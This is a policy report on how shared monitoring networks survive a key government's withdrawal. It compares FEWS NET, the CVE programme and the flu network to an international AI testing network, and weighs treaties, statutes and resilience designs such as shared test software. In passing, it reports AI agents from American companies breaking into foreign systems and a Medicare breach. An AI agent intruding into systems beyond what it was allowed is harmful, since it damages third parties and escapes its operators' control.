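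The network covered more than 30 countries, but one US aid agency, USAID, paid for it and hired a contractor, Chemonics International, to manage it. On 27 January 2025, as part of Trump's freeze on foreign aid, USAID ordered Chemonics to stop work. The network's website went offline two days later, according to Context's *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*.

Users lost new forecasts and the site's data, which researchers around the world had used for their own analysis, Kent (2025) reported for CNN in *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*. There was no money to pay staff in Washington or in the countries they monitored.

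In early March a source told Kent that USAID had indicated FEWS NET qualified for a waiver for life-saving aid, but aid workers did not yet know what work could resume, or when. Other USAID staff and contractors told her that almost all humanitarian programmes remained stopped despite such waivers, because the agency was not processing payments and had nobody in Washington to manage the contracts.

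Aid groups had a few other sources to turn to:

- **The US Geological Survey**, which worked with FEWS NET, had a website of its own and began to restore some of the missing information there. Its programme manager, Mike Budde, said the site was in no way a replacement.
- **The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC)**, a UN-backed system, also rates how severe food crises are.
- **HungerMap**, from the UN's World Food Programme, publishes separate data on hunger.

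Experts considered FEWS NET better than these alternatives, partly because it published more often. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy, warned that such systems lose credibility if governments can influence them, for example by controlling where analysts collect data. Governments often resist the word "famine" because it can scare off investors.

Nobody has a good measure of the harm the shutdown did. Daniel Maxwell, a food security expert at Tufts University, told Kent that the freeze on food aid was doing more immediate damage than the loss of the forecasts. But he expected aid agencies to need the forecasts soon to decide where the remaining food should go. Because the United States cut both at once, their effects are hard to separate.

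FEWS NET published one report in May 2025, compared with dozens in a normal year. It was back online by 25 June, according to *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* (Mersie, 2025). That was 147 days after the site went offline. The return was gradual, and in August Michigan Public (2025) still described the system as coming back. Its management was moving to the State Department because Trump had dismantled USAID.

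### What came back

The restored system had gaps. It stopped reporting on Gaza in the autumn of 2025. In early August 2026, Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now runs Refugees International, checked its website and found Somalia blank on the map, although about 6.5 million Somalis were short of food. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) adds that Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen were missing from a regular forecast published on 14 August.

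The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, cost and access. Konyndyk believed the administration did not want its own analysts to document the damage from its aid cuts. The United States had cut aid to all three countries, which is consistent with his explanation. But officials may simply have seen little use in forecasts for places where they no longer planned to send much food.

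Several organisations and former USAID employees protested, and on 31 August the State Department said reporting on the three countries would resume in September. Users had got the website back in less than half a year, but the government could still remove a country from it without announcing a decision. A missing forecast may therefore mean either that a country has no emergency or that nobody was allowed to look for one.

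### The software catalogue that nearly lost its contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has assigned standard numbers to publicly known security flaws since 1999. Clubic's *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (2026) explains that without these numbers, two security teams discussing a flaw could not be sure they meant the same one.

By August 2026, 510 organisations in 42 countries could assign CVE numbers and publish the records. But a single American non-profit, MITRE, runs the CVE programme under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

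On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that federal funding for the CVE programme would lapse the next day. Companies and security experts raised the alarm, and CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the $57.8 million contract included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, which CISA used.

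MITRE and CISA explained the scare differently. MITRE thanked the government after finding "incremental funding" to keep the programme going, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Matt Hartman, then a senior CISA official, said the problem was with administering the contract, not a shortage of money. Both agreed that the service had continued without interruption. Governments and companies abroad had learned that they could lose the catalogue with one day's warning, which mattered more to them than the cause.

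Within a day, a member of the CVE board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised scheme for numbering flaws, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep issuing them if the system faltered. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed its own system for identifying flaws.

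March 2026 then passed without another crisis. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and in January the board learned that there would be "no funding cliff". According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the programme had previously competed for leftover money in CISA's budget but now appears to have protected funding. The CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans. Pete Allor, one of its founders, saw less need to replace the programme now that its funding was secure.

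The new arrangement is hard for outsiders to judge because the contract is secret. One board member asked to see it at several meetings, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections. The board has 24 members and mainly gives advice, while MITRE makes the final decisions. CISA has made clear that it wants to stay in charge. In September 2025 one of its officials, Andersen, argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that the programme's future belonged to the agency. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by August 2026 there was a proposal to formalise the programme, although officials warned against rigid rules.

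### Europe's partial substitute

ENISA built most of its capacity inside the American CVE programme. It could assign CVE numbers from January 2024, and in November 2025 it became a "root", an organisation that oversees other numbering authorities. By August 2026 it oversaw 20 of them, including 12 it had trained and eight that had moved over from MITRE. More than 90 other European authorities could make the same move.

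This gives European organisations a supervisor in Europe, but it is still part of a programme that relies on an American contract. ENISA's separate European vulnerability database is closer to a backup. Some European organisations would like to rely on it more because they don't want to send technical data to a system funded by the US government. CSO Online reported early discussions about changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA number instead of a CVE number.

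A second numbering system would protect Europe if the American one failed. But if both kept running and their numbers diverged, security teams would again have to work out whether two reports described the same flaw, which is the problem CVE was meant to solve.

Secure funding alone cannot solve either system's growing workload. The CVE programme had published more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), and one forecast put the year's total at about 96,000. AI models such as Claude Mythos have sped up the discovery of flaws. CISA now wants to improve the quality of the records, since uneven reports become harder to correct as more arrive.

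### Why the results differed

| | Influenza | Famine | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | More than 150 national centres and seven larger laboratories | Contractors paid by the US government | Hundreds of numbering authorities and one central operator |
| What the United States gets from it | Viruses from abroad and advice on its own vaccine | Advice on where to send food aid | Standard names for flaws in its own systems |
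| Public warning | A year before the formal exit, almost none before the data stop | None | One day, followed by an 11-month extension |
| Longest interruption | No missed vaccine meeting | About five months | None |
| Situation in 2026 | US laboratories take part from outside WHO | Reports continue, with some countries missing for months | Funding continues on secret terms |

Having many centres helped the flu network. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University told CIDRAP that its designers had given several laboratories the same abilities so that others could carry on if one had a problem. The most urgent repair was fairly simple, because rich countries only had to pay for their own parcels. If the CDC's scientists had stayed away altogether, those countries could not have replaced them as quickly.

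Relying on a single operator does not always lead to a shutdown. MITRE is as central to CVE as Chemonics was to FEWS NET, yet CVE never stopped. One likely reason is that American companies and government agencies use CVE themselves, so they would have felt its loss at once and could complain to officials. The people who benefit most from famine warnings live in countries such as Somalia and have little influence in Washington.

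The two scares also had different causes. The administration froze foreign aid deliberately, whereas the lapse in CVE's contract seems to have been an oversight or a budget problem that nobody wanted. An official can correct an oversight in one evening but has much less freedom to undo the president's policy. There are too few cases to tell how much of CVE's quick rescue was due to its American users and how much to the lack of any real opposition.

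The United States created FEWS NET partly for its own use, since the forecasts helped it direct food aid. Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID under George W. Bush, compared losing the network to taking the steering wheel off a truck full of grain. Once the United States gave much less aid to a country, it had less use for forecasts there, and other users had to rely on its generosity. A mutual interest in a network can therefore weaken even if the network does not change.

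The United States and the rest of the flu network still have strong reasons to cooperate. The US Food and Drug Administration uses WHO's recommendations as a guide for American vaccines, and WHO bases those recommendations on viruses from all over the world. Jernigan pointed out that the CDC gets those viruses and other laboratories get the CDC's specialised testing. The US defence department has its own surveillance network, but it covers less of the world, and the department describes it as a complement to WHO's. This probably explains why the US administration still let its scientists attend the meeting even though it had left WHO.

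Advance warning helped only when contributions continued in the meantime. WHO's one-year notice period delayed the formal exit, but American money and data stopped within days. The CVE extension was shorter but more useful, because the catalogue kept running while ENISA and others prepared alternatives. FEWS NET's users had to look for substitutes after losing the forecasts and the archive.

### How far this applies to AI

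The flu network is the most encouraging of these cases but a poor guide to testing unreleased AI models. Flu viruses spread across borders, so if American laboratories stop sharing samples, Canadian or Japanese scientists may still find the same virus in their own patients. An unreleased model stays on one company's servers. In the flu calculation, a laboratory that lost 60% of its samples still had a 57% chance of spotting a rare variant. An institute without access to a model can't test it at all, and testing other companies' models won't make up for that.

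AI institutes need the consent of a few developers to test models, and the US government can get those developers to refuse, as it apparently did in September 2026. Flu networks don't depend on such consent, because a national centre reveals no trade secrets when it ships a sample, and no company can stop a doctor from testing a patient. Rich countries fixed the problem with shipping by paying more, but other members could not overcome the developers' refusal that way.

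The flu network depends on a small industry, in which seven manufacturers make more than 85% of the world's seasonal flu vaccine. But those companies also rely on WHO's experts to tell them which strains to put in the vaccine. An AI company can finish and sell a model without an institute's help, so it has less reason to defend the institute when its government objects.

The United States also needs foreign AI testers less than it needs foreign virus samples. American testers could in principle find the same weaknesses in American models that UK AISI finds, but American scientists can't learn which flu viruses are spreading in Kenya unless someone there takes samples.

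This difference is smaller for AI incidents. When an American company's agent breaks into a foreign system, some of the best evidence may be in that system's records, as it was on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used. American officials who want to know what American models are doing abroad therefore have a practical reason to exchange reports with other governments, even if they don't want to share access to new models.

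National rivalry is another obstacle to copying the flu network for AI. Laboratories in China, Russia and the United States all belong to the flu network, and each country's vaccine improves when the others share what they find. With AI, the US government may see a disadvantage in letting even allies examine a new model, which would make it harder to build a network whose main laboratories are in rival countries.

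The older networks also had decades to become useful to the people who later defended them. The flu network was more than 70 years old when the CDC stopped communicating with it, FEWS NET was almost 40, and CVE was more than 25. Former officials, aid groups and security companies knew what they would lose. Few people outside the AI institutes use the testing network's guides yet, so an American withdrawal would probably cause less protest.

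The famine-warning network FEWS NET is a closer comparison for assessments that one government controls. The US testing centre stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, so other governments can no longer infer much from the absence of an American warning about a model, just as they can't infer much from a blank space on the famine map.

CVE is the most useful model for incident sharing. Google and the software company Red Hat both oversee numbering authorities in it, so competing companies can agree on a common way to record flaws, even flaws in their own products. A shared numbering system for AI incidents would let governments confirm they were discussing the same incident without revealing how an attack worked.

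But outside researchers can find flaws in a program by studying their own copy of it, whereas many AI incidents, like the Medicare breach, leave traces only in the developer's logs or the victim's. Defenders also learn very little from a number. A security executive told SC Media that they need to know whether attackers can exploit a flaw, whether attackers are already doing so, and what the flaw affects. Governments would need the same kind of detail after an AI incident.

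## Whether a treaty or a statute would make a network last

The famine forecasts and the software catalogue ran on contracts that one government agency could end. The AI testing network doesn't even have a contract, so an obvious remedy is a firmer legal basis. Governments could turn the network's mission statement into a treaty, or each could write its own institute's duties and budget into national law.

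Supporters of a treaty can make three claims. A government has to leave a treaty openly, which may damage its reputation, so it should be slower to leave. A notice period gives the other members time to prepare or to persuade the departing government to stay. A founding text makes it harder for a few members to change the network's purpose. Research on treaties partly supports all three claims.

### Leaving a treaty is legal

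*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Governments ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or about 21 times for every withdrawal. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member.

The low rate doesn't prove that legal form keeps governments from leaving. Governments mostly ratify treaties they already expect to keep, and Helfer did not count exits from informal agreements for comparison. Some of the exits he counted were also friendly, as when a government dropped an old labour convention because it had ratified the new version. Older treaties had lost members more often (14% of those from 1945 to 1949). Helfer thinks this may mean that treaties have a limited useful life, but the older treaties had also had more time to lose members.

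A government that breaks a treaty gives the other parties legal grounds to retaliate, but it can avoid this by following the withdrawal clause. Helfer found that the formalities of withdrawal are usually light. Most clauses don't require a government to give reasons, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties often do require an explanation, but the departing government decides whether its reasons are good enough.

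Omitting an exit clause from a treaty doesn't stop members from leaving. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization after the Second World War, although neither body's rules provided for withdrawal. All of them returned within a few years. The organisations treated the absence as a pause in participation, and returning members often paid part of the dues they had missed.

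Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, notes that in practice a government can always withdraw from a treaty, whatever its terms. He argues that treaties make promises more credible because governments stake their reputations on them, while informal agreements are useful because they are less visible and easier to change. His historical cases include exchange-rate accords, arms control and the Cuban missile crisis, which the two sides settled informally.

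In one of his cases, an informal promise survived under a hostile new government. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. His successor, Ronald Reagan, said it "simply legitimizes an arms race". Yet Reagan's administration promised not to undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union also held back. He renewed the promise in June 1985 and abandoned it the following year. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was fully binding, but George W. Bush lawfully withdrew the United States from it in 2002 after six months' notice. In both cases the president's interest in the bargain seems to have mattered more than its legal status. Reagan still wanted limits on Soviet missiles, while Bush wanted to build defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned.

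### What a notice period buys

Helfer thinks notice periods make governments think twice and leave time to renegotiate. The Paris climate agreement is the strongest example in their favor. No member could give notice in the agreement's first three years, and a member that gave notice had to wait another year to leave. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. The country rejoined under Joe Biden after just 107 days.

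The protection was much weaker the second time because the three-year ban had expired. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, he had to wait only a year. If a president gives notice on taking office, a one-year notice period will always end within the same term. A treaty would need a four-year notice period to guarantee that the decision is left to the next president, and few governments would accept one.

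A notice period also keeps a government on the list of members without making it do any work. Galbraith, writing in Verfassungsblog about the American withdrawals of January 2026, expected the United States to cut its participation and funding as far as it could during the notice periods. The one-year notice period at the WHO did not keep American flu data flowing. Even a clear legal duty to pay may not help, since the United States is far behind on its UN dues.

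A notice clause in an AI testing treaty would have the same weakness. The US centre could remain a member for a year without running any joint tests, and the clause would not require American companies to give UK AISI a model.

A treaty can also make it harder for a country to rejoin after leaving. Galbraith points out that a future president who wanted to rejoin the Paris agreement would first have to rejoin the UN climate convention, which was on Trump's list. She thinks the president could rely on the Senate's 1992 consent, but nobody has tried this. An American institute that stopped attending the testing network's meetings could just start attending again. This advantage of informality matters because about half of the countries that withdraw from international organisations later return.

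### Can a founding text protect the purpose?

The testing network dropped "safety" from its name without amending a treaty. If its purpose had been part of a binding text, members would have had to debate the change and perhaps send it to their parliaments.

But a treaty or statute protects a network's purpose only if it is fairly precise. A treaty that only promised cooperation on AI science would permit almost anything. Precision is risky, though, because the field changes so fast. In late 2024 the members were comparing scores on school maths problems, and by July 2025 they were testing whether AI agents would commit fraud. A treaty that listed the tests in detail would have been out of date within a year.

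Governments often deal with this kind of uncertainty by agreeing to cooperate for a limited time. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that they use fixed terms more often when the future is harder to predict. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the UN and concluded between 1925 and 2004. One set of coders recorded the problem each agreement had to solve and another recorded its design, so that judgements about one would not influence the other. She reports that the typical agreement has a fixed term, as do more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones.

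*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) uses coffee agreements to explain how an expiry date can keep cooperation going. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but African producers were growing quickly and expected to deserve more later. Because the agreement would expire, the African producers could accept its quotas for a few years and then bargain again. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Cooperation lasted about 25 years under a series of expiring agreements.

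A fixed term would give every member of an AI network a date to revise the work without threatening to leave. It would also let a reluctant government leave by doing nothing when the term ended. Koremenos shows that governments choose fixed terms when they are uncertain, which is some evidence that the terms are useful to them. Her sample contains no informal networks, so it can't show whether the testing network would last longer as a treaty.

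In the closest thing to a direct test of legal form, Julian Nyarko found that American treaties approved by the Senate stay in force longer than executive agreements, which a president can conclude without a two-thirds Senate vote. Koremenos objects that he counted agreements as failures even when the parties had planned for them to expire. Among the 76 agreements in her sample that involve the United States, executive agreements are much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. They may therefore end sooner because of the problems they dealt with, and may be no easier to abandon than treaties.

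Her book also suggests which parts of the network's work would gain most from binding rules. Countries may argue over whose version of a technical standard to adopt, but once they have settled on one, they have little reason to depart from it. Penalties are more useful where each member gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Shared testing methods mostly resemble technical standards, so a treaty would add little to the network's guides. It would do more for incident reports, because a government may want everyone else's warnings while keeping quiet about its own companies' accidents.

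### Would the United States join?

Helfer describes a trade-off that anyone drafting an AI treaty would face. If leaving is too easy, members will go when cooperation becomes inconvenient, but if it is too hard, some governments won't join, or will join and then break the rules.

The obstacles are greatest for the United States, where a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Lipson says governments choose informal agreements partly to avoid ratification. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, adds that governments may disagree about how formal a body should be, and that power helps decide which of them prevails. The United States has most of that power in AI testing, and in autumn 2026 it would not even issue a joint statement with the rest of the G7.

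A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the refusal of one member could matter. Let *j* be the chance that the United States joins and *s* the chance that it is still contributing after its next change of policy:

*Chance of lasting American participation = j × s*

| Form | Chance of joining (*j*) | Chance of still contributing (*s*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal network | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
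| Treaty, if the Senate is favourable | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Treaty, if the Senate is hostile | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, a treaty that guaranteed that the United States would stay permanently once it joined (*s* = 1) would still be the worse choice if the chance of it joining were below 0.45. The calculation leaves out the treaty's effect on the other nine members, who might gain from binding one another even if the United States did not join.

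A president could avoid a Senate vote by concluding an executive agreement, which still binds the country under international law. This would make joining more likely, but the next president could leave just as easily.

The other governments could also offer the United States something in return. Helfer cites research by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach on harm that crosses borders. When a powerful country harms a weaker one, the weaker country usually has to offer an incentive for a solution, because its threats have little effect. Many of the AI agents that break into foreign systems come from American companies. Australia can't easily force the United States to report those incidents, but it could offer evidence from its own systems in exchange. A treaty with limits on exit might then reassure each side that the other would keep its part of the bargain.

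### The law at home

National law affects an institute's daily work, while a treaty mainly affects its government's promises to other countries. Helfer (2019) observes in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* that leaving a treaty often ends the obligation in both international and domestic law. But if a parliament has written the duty into its own statute, the duty can survive the exit until parliament repeals the statute.

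The five best-known members of the testing network rest on quite different foundations.

| Body | Legal basis | Who can change its role |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | Created by the Commerce Department in 2023 inside NIST, which has a statute of its own | The Commerce Secretary or the White House |
| UK AISI | Created by ministers inside the government's technology department, without an Act of Parliament | Ministers |
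| EU AI Office | Created by a decision of the European Commission in January 2024; the AI Act gives the Commission the powers that the office uses | The Commission can reorganise the office, but only EU lawmakers can change the powers |
| Japanese institute | Set up by government decision in 2024 inside an existing public agency for information technology | The government |
| South Korean institute | Set up in 2024 inside a state-funded research institute; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run such a body | The minister, within limits set by the National Assembly |

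The EU has the strongest legal protection. When it wanted to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the Parliament and the member states had to agree an amending regulation in public. By contrast, the White House stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments by instructing officials. South Korea's law is weaker than Europe's because it allows the minister to run an institute but does not require it.

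Britain's institute has the least legal backing and is probably the most influential of the national institutes. Successive governments have kept it and raised its funding because they found it useful. The American centre lost a legal support when Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, but it carried on. So an institute can last without a statute, but it then depends on each new minister's opinion of it.

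The AI Security and Innovation Act, with $20 million in funding, is the smaller of the two proposals in Congress to put the US centre into law. Some members wanted more, but House rules barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, according to Transformer. The bill would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST.

The $100 million draft, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would move the centre out of NIST, keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. But the draft would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, which left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

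A statute might have prevented some of the centre's troubles in 2026. A legal duty to publish assessments would have made the June order much harder to give. Listing the centre's duties in law might also have stopped the White House from handing its work to other agencies. But the president could still have dismissed the centre's director after four days unless Congress had restricted the grounds for dismissal. And a bill that authorises $100 million provides no money until Congress appropriates it.

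A determined administration may also ignore the law or find a way round it. Congress had recognised USAID as an agency in a 1998 statute and funded it every year, but the Trump administration dismantled it. The statute gave opponents grounds to sue, but many of the staff had gone by the time judges ruled, and an AI testing team would be just as hard to reassemble.

A statute is still more likely to pass than a treaty in the United States, because it needs no two-thirds vote for ratification and its supporters can attach it to a larger bill. The drawback for the network's other members is that if Congress defined the centre's job as protecting American security and industry, its duties might be too narrow for a later president who wanted closer cooperation abroad.

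### AI bodies with formal mandates

Several newer bodies have or are acquiring more formal foundations than the testing network. Tanner and colleagues describe three of these bodies, along with Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative on the supply of chips and minerals.

| Body | Basis | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Mandate from the General Assembly | Three-year remit |
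| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | General Assembly resolution | One more session, in New York in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement proposed by China | 29 countries have signed |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration, launched in December 2025 | 24 signatories |

A formal mandate can be short. All 193 UN members could take part in the first session of the dialogue in July 2026, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more, in May. The panel's remit is longer, so it could for a time be writing reports with no dialogue at which to present them. The May session coincides with a review of the UN's wider digital agreement, which gives governments a convenient time to extend the dialogue. Koremenos would see nothing wrong with a trial period of this kind. The danger is that the dialogue will lapse if governments can't agree to extend it.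 The testing network needs no such agreement and continues unless its members stop.

The UN process also shows how membership affects purpose. In the consultations before the first session, governments put help for countries with less AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If all UN members negotiated a founding text for AI testing, they might well put training and access ahead of dangerous capabilities.

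China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to cooperate on innovation, so it is not a direct rival to the testing network. The agreement may give it a more stable structure, but it would still depend heavily on China. If China lost interest, the other signatories would have the agreement but would need to find another sponsor.

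Pax Silica gained almost as many signatories in about half a year without binding any of them. The two totals are weak evidence of which form is better, because each effort has a powerful sponsor that some governments may have joined to please. But Pax Silica does show that the Trump administration will lead an international group on AI when the commitments are loose and the subject suits it. It would therefore be easier to keep American officials in an informal testing network than in a treaty body.

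The AI summits face the same choice between structure and political support. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argues that a secretariat and fixed membership rules would help each summit build on the last, but that too much structure could make the series lose the support of presidents and prime ministers, which it depends on. Leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it to suit themselves. The paper is a policy briefing informed by a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, so its argument rests on experienced judgement rather than measurement. Henry de Zoete, one of its main authors, now directs UK AISI.

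Velasco and colleagues recommend a small permanent team that would work alongside staff from each host country. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together, and members would choose hosts two years ahead. The Paris summit of February 2025 shows why they wanted more continuity. France widened the agenda to subjects such as culture and the future of work, and safety became one topic among several.

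Choosing hosts early also helps when governments change, because a new prime minister who inherits a scheduled summit has to either cancel it publicly or host it, and most politicians would rather host. But planning with the next host also gives that government an early say. If the G7 had worked this way on AI in 2026, France would have had to write its proposal for a testing and incident group jointly with the United States.

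## Designs that spread a network's work among members

Governments can make the testing network less dependent on the United States without a treaty or a new law. Most of the designs below need only an agreement among the institutes, and some are already partly in place.

| Design | Loss it limits | In place by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator outside the pivotal member | Meetings and joint guidance stop | Yes, Britain |
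| A lead and a named deputy for each task | A skill disappears with one institute | Leads, but no deputies on record |
| Open test software | Members can't run tests | Yes, Inspect and Moonshot |
| Copies of shared data in several countries | Members can't repeat old tests | No published rule |
| Pooled or multi-year funding | Work stops when one donor does | One four-year pledge, no common fund |
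| Agreements between pairs of governments | Contact ends if the network stalls | Yes, several |
| Company agreements with several governments | Findings reach only one government | Yes, but mostly without early access |
| Terms for doing less and coming back | Absences cause confusion, and returning is awkward | No |

### A coordinator outside the pivotal member

A coordinator arranges meetings, circulates drafts and reminds members of what they agreed to do. If the coordinator is the member most likely to step back, joint work can stop because nobody sends the invitations. The United States was the network's first chair, but Britain became coordinator in December 2025. Seven months later the members completed their first guide, despite the turmoil at the US centre.

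Coordinating the network takes up some officials' time and gives British priorities more weight. Britain is also an awkward choice for a network that wants to rely less on Washington, because UK AISI can test the newest American models only if Washington doesn't object. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, stressed that working with other countries did not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, Reuters reported. As coordinator, Britain may avoid subjects that would annoy the Americans. A deputy coordinator, such as Canada or Singapore, could keep its own copies of the files and contact lists, which would protect the network if Britain changed its policy.

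A permanent secretariat would need salaries and a host country. It might also have to be large to make much difference, since the organisations that Debre and Dijkstra found to be safer had more than 50 permanent staff.

### Specialists with deputies

In this design, one institute leads each task and another is its named deputy. The deputy runs part of every test on its own equipment and keeps the code and instructions, so it can run the next round alone if the lead drops out.

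The network's joint tests already have lead members, mainly Singapore and Britain. According to Adan and colleagues, the leads also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results in every joint test. For the language tests of February 2025, Singapore wrote the guide for human graders and the software that calculated the scores. Singapore is therefore a pivotal member for language testing, and its departure could harm that work more than an American departure would.

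Several members have part of the experience a deputy needs. Kenya has written tasks but has no record of running them, while the EU's AI Office has run tests that others designed. Australia is probably the closest to ready, because it ran tests independently in both later exercises.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant receive models and computing power directly, and that each lead the work on at least one category of harm and decide how to score it. They want to make the institutes more independent, but the same changes would also train deputies and might improve the results. In the test of AI agents, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member to check the Telugu and Hindi grading.

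The main drawback is the staff time required. A deputy that copies the lead's software will also copy its mistakes, so it should write some of its own tests, which takes longer.

### Inspect

Inspect is the network's best example of work that can remain in use after its author stops participating. UK AISI released it publicly in May 2024. Evaluators use it to set up a multi-step test, run it on different models, score the answers and keep a detailed log. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests.

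The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, the institute's main testing program, and that other governments have adopted it. Apollo Research, a private safety organisation, gave up its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that Apollo would have needed months to build.

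Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. A future British government could stop maintaining the program but couldn't recall existing copies. Other institutes could get the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) when it came out on 26 September, four days after OpenAI and Anthropic released models that UK AISI had reportedly not been allowed to test.

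Users of Inspect Evals still depend on whoever pays for repairs. UK AISI funded its development and maintenance, and the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported volunteer coordination, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). If both funders stopped their support, the tests would keep working for a while but would break as companies changed how their models connect to other software. A second institute with the authority to approve changes would reduce that risk. A Canadian institute would be a natural choice because Canada's Vector Institute helped create the collection.

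Software is also only part of what a tester needs. UK AISI's playbook, released in 2026, describes four other layers:

- an isolated place to run untrusted code
- controlled connections to the companies' models
- a workspace with data and computing power for each researcher
- enough hardware to run the largest downloadable models.

Another institute can copy the plans for free but has to pay for the machines. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. Developers may also train their models on public tests, by accident or on purpose, and a high score then proves little. Institutes therefore also need some private tests and have to decide who may hold them.

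### Copies of shared data

After a joint test, members could store the prompts, translations, human grades and logs in at least two countries, with written permission to reuse them. If one institute closed its archive, another could repeat the test on a newer model. Users of the famine warning system FEWS NET had no such protection when its archive went offline along with its forecasts.

It is unclear how much the testing network does this. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun or reuse the agent tests it helped write. They recommend that participants be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they worked on.

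Each extra copy also creates another place from which the data can leak. Suppose that in any year each holder has a 10% chance of losing or withdrawing its copy and a 2% chance of leaking it. These numbers are invented. With *n* independent holders:

*Chance that no copy remains = 0.10ⁿ*

*Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ*

| Holders | No copy remains | At least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
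| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 18% |

A second copy is worth keeping because it cuts the risk of loss by nine percentage points and raises the risk of a leak by two. Going from three holders to ten adds about 12 points of leak risk and almost no protection against loss, so two or three holders are enough for sensitive data. The calculation assumes that the holders are independent, so it fails if, for instance, they all store their copies with the same American cloud company.

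### What to share with whom

Thurnherr's 2025 proposal for the British and American institutes sorts information into three tiers, based on whether it involves company secrets and how dangerous a leak would be.

| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing and managing risk, test software, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute | Share with the whole network by default |
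| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, early research, test results shared after a model's release, forecasts of what models will be able to do | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results and access before release, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Keep out of the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

The most useful warnings are generally the most dangerous to share. A common definition of an incident is harmless but warns no one. A test result from before a model's release could give a government time to protect its hospitals and banks, but a leak could show competitors or attackers what to work on. Even a forecast can be risky, because a criminal who learns that a model is good at finding software flaws has a reason to steal it.

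Companies that lose trust in an institute may also tell it less, and Thurnherr adds that the institute may not know what to ask for. In the leak calculation, each additional holder of the information raises the risk of a leak, so a company may object to a ten-member network even if it trusts every member.

Her tiers and the calculation together suggest that all ten members should get the first kind of information, two or three should get most of the second, and only the lead and one close ally should get the third. The network would then be least protected against losing its most valuable information.

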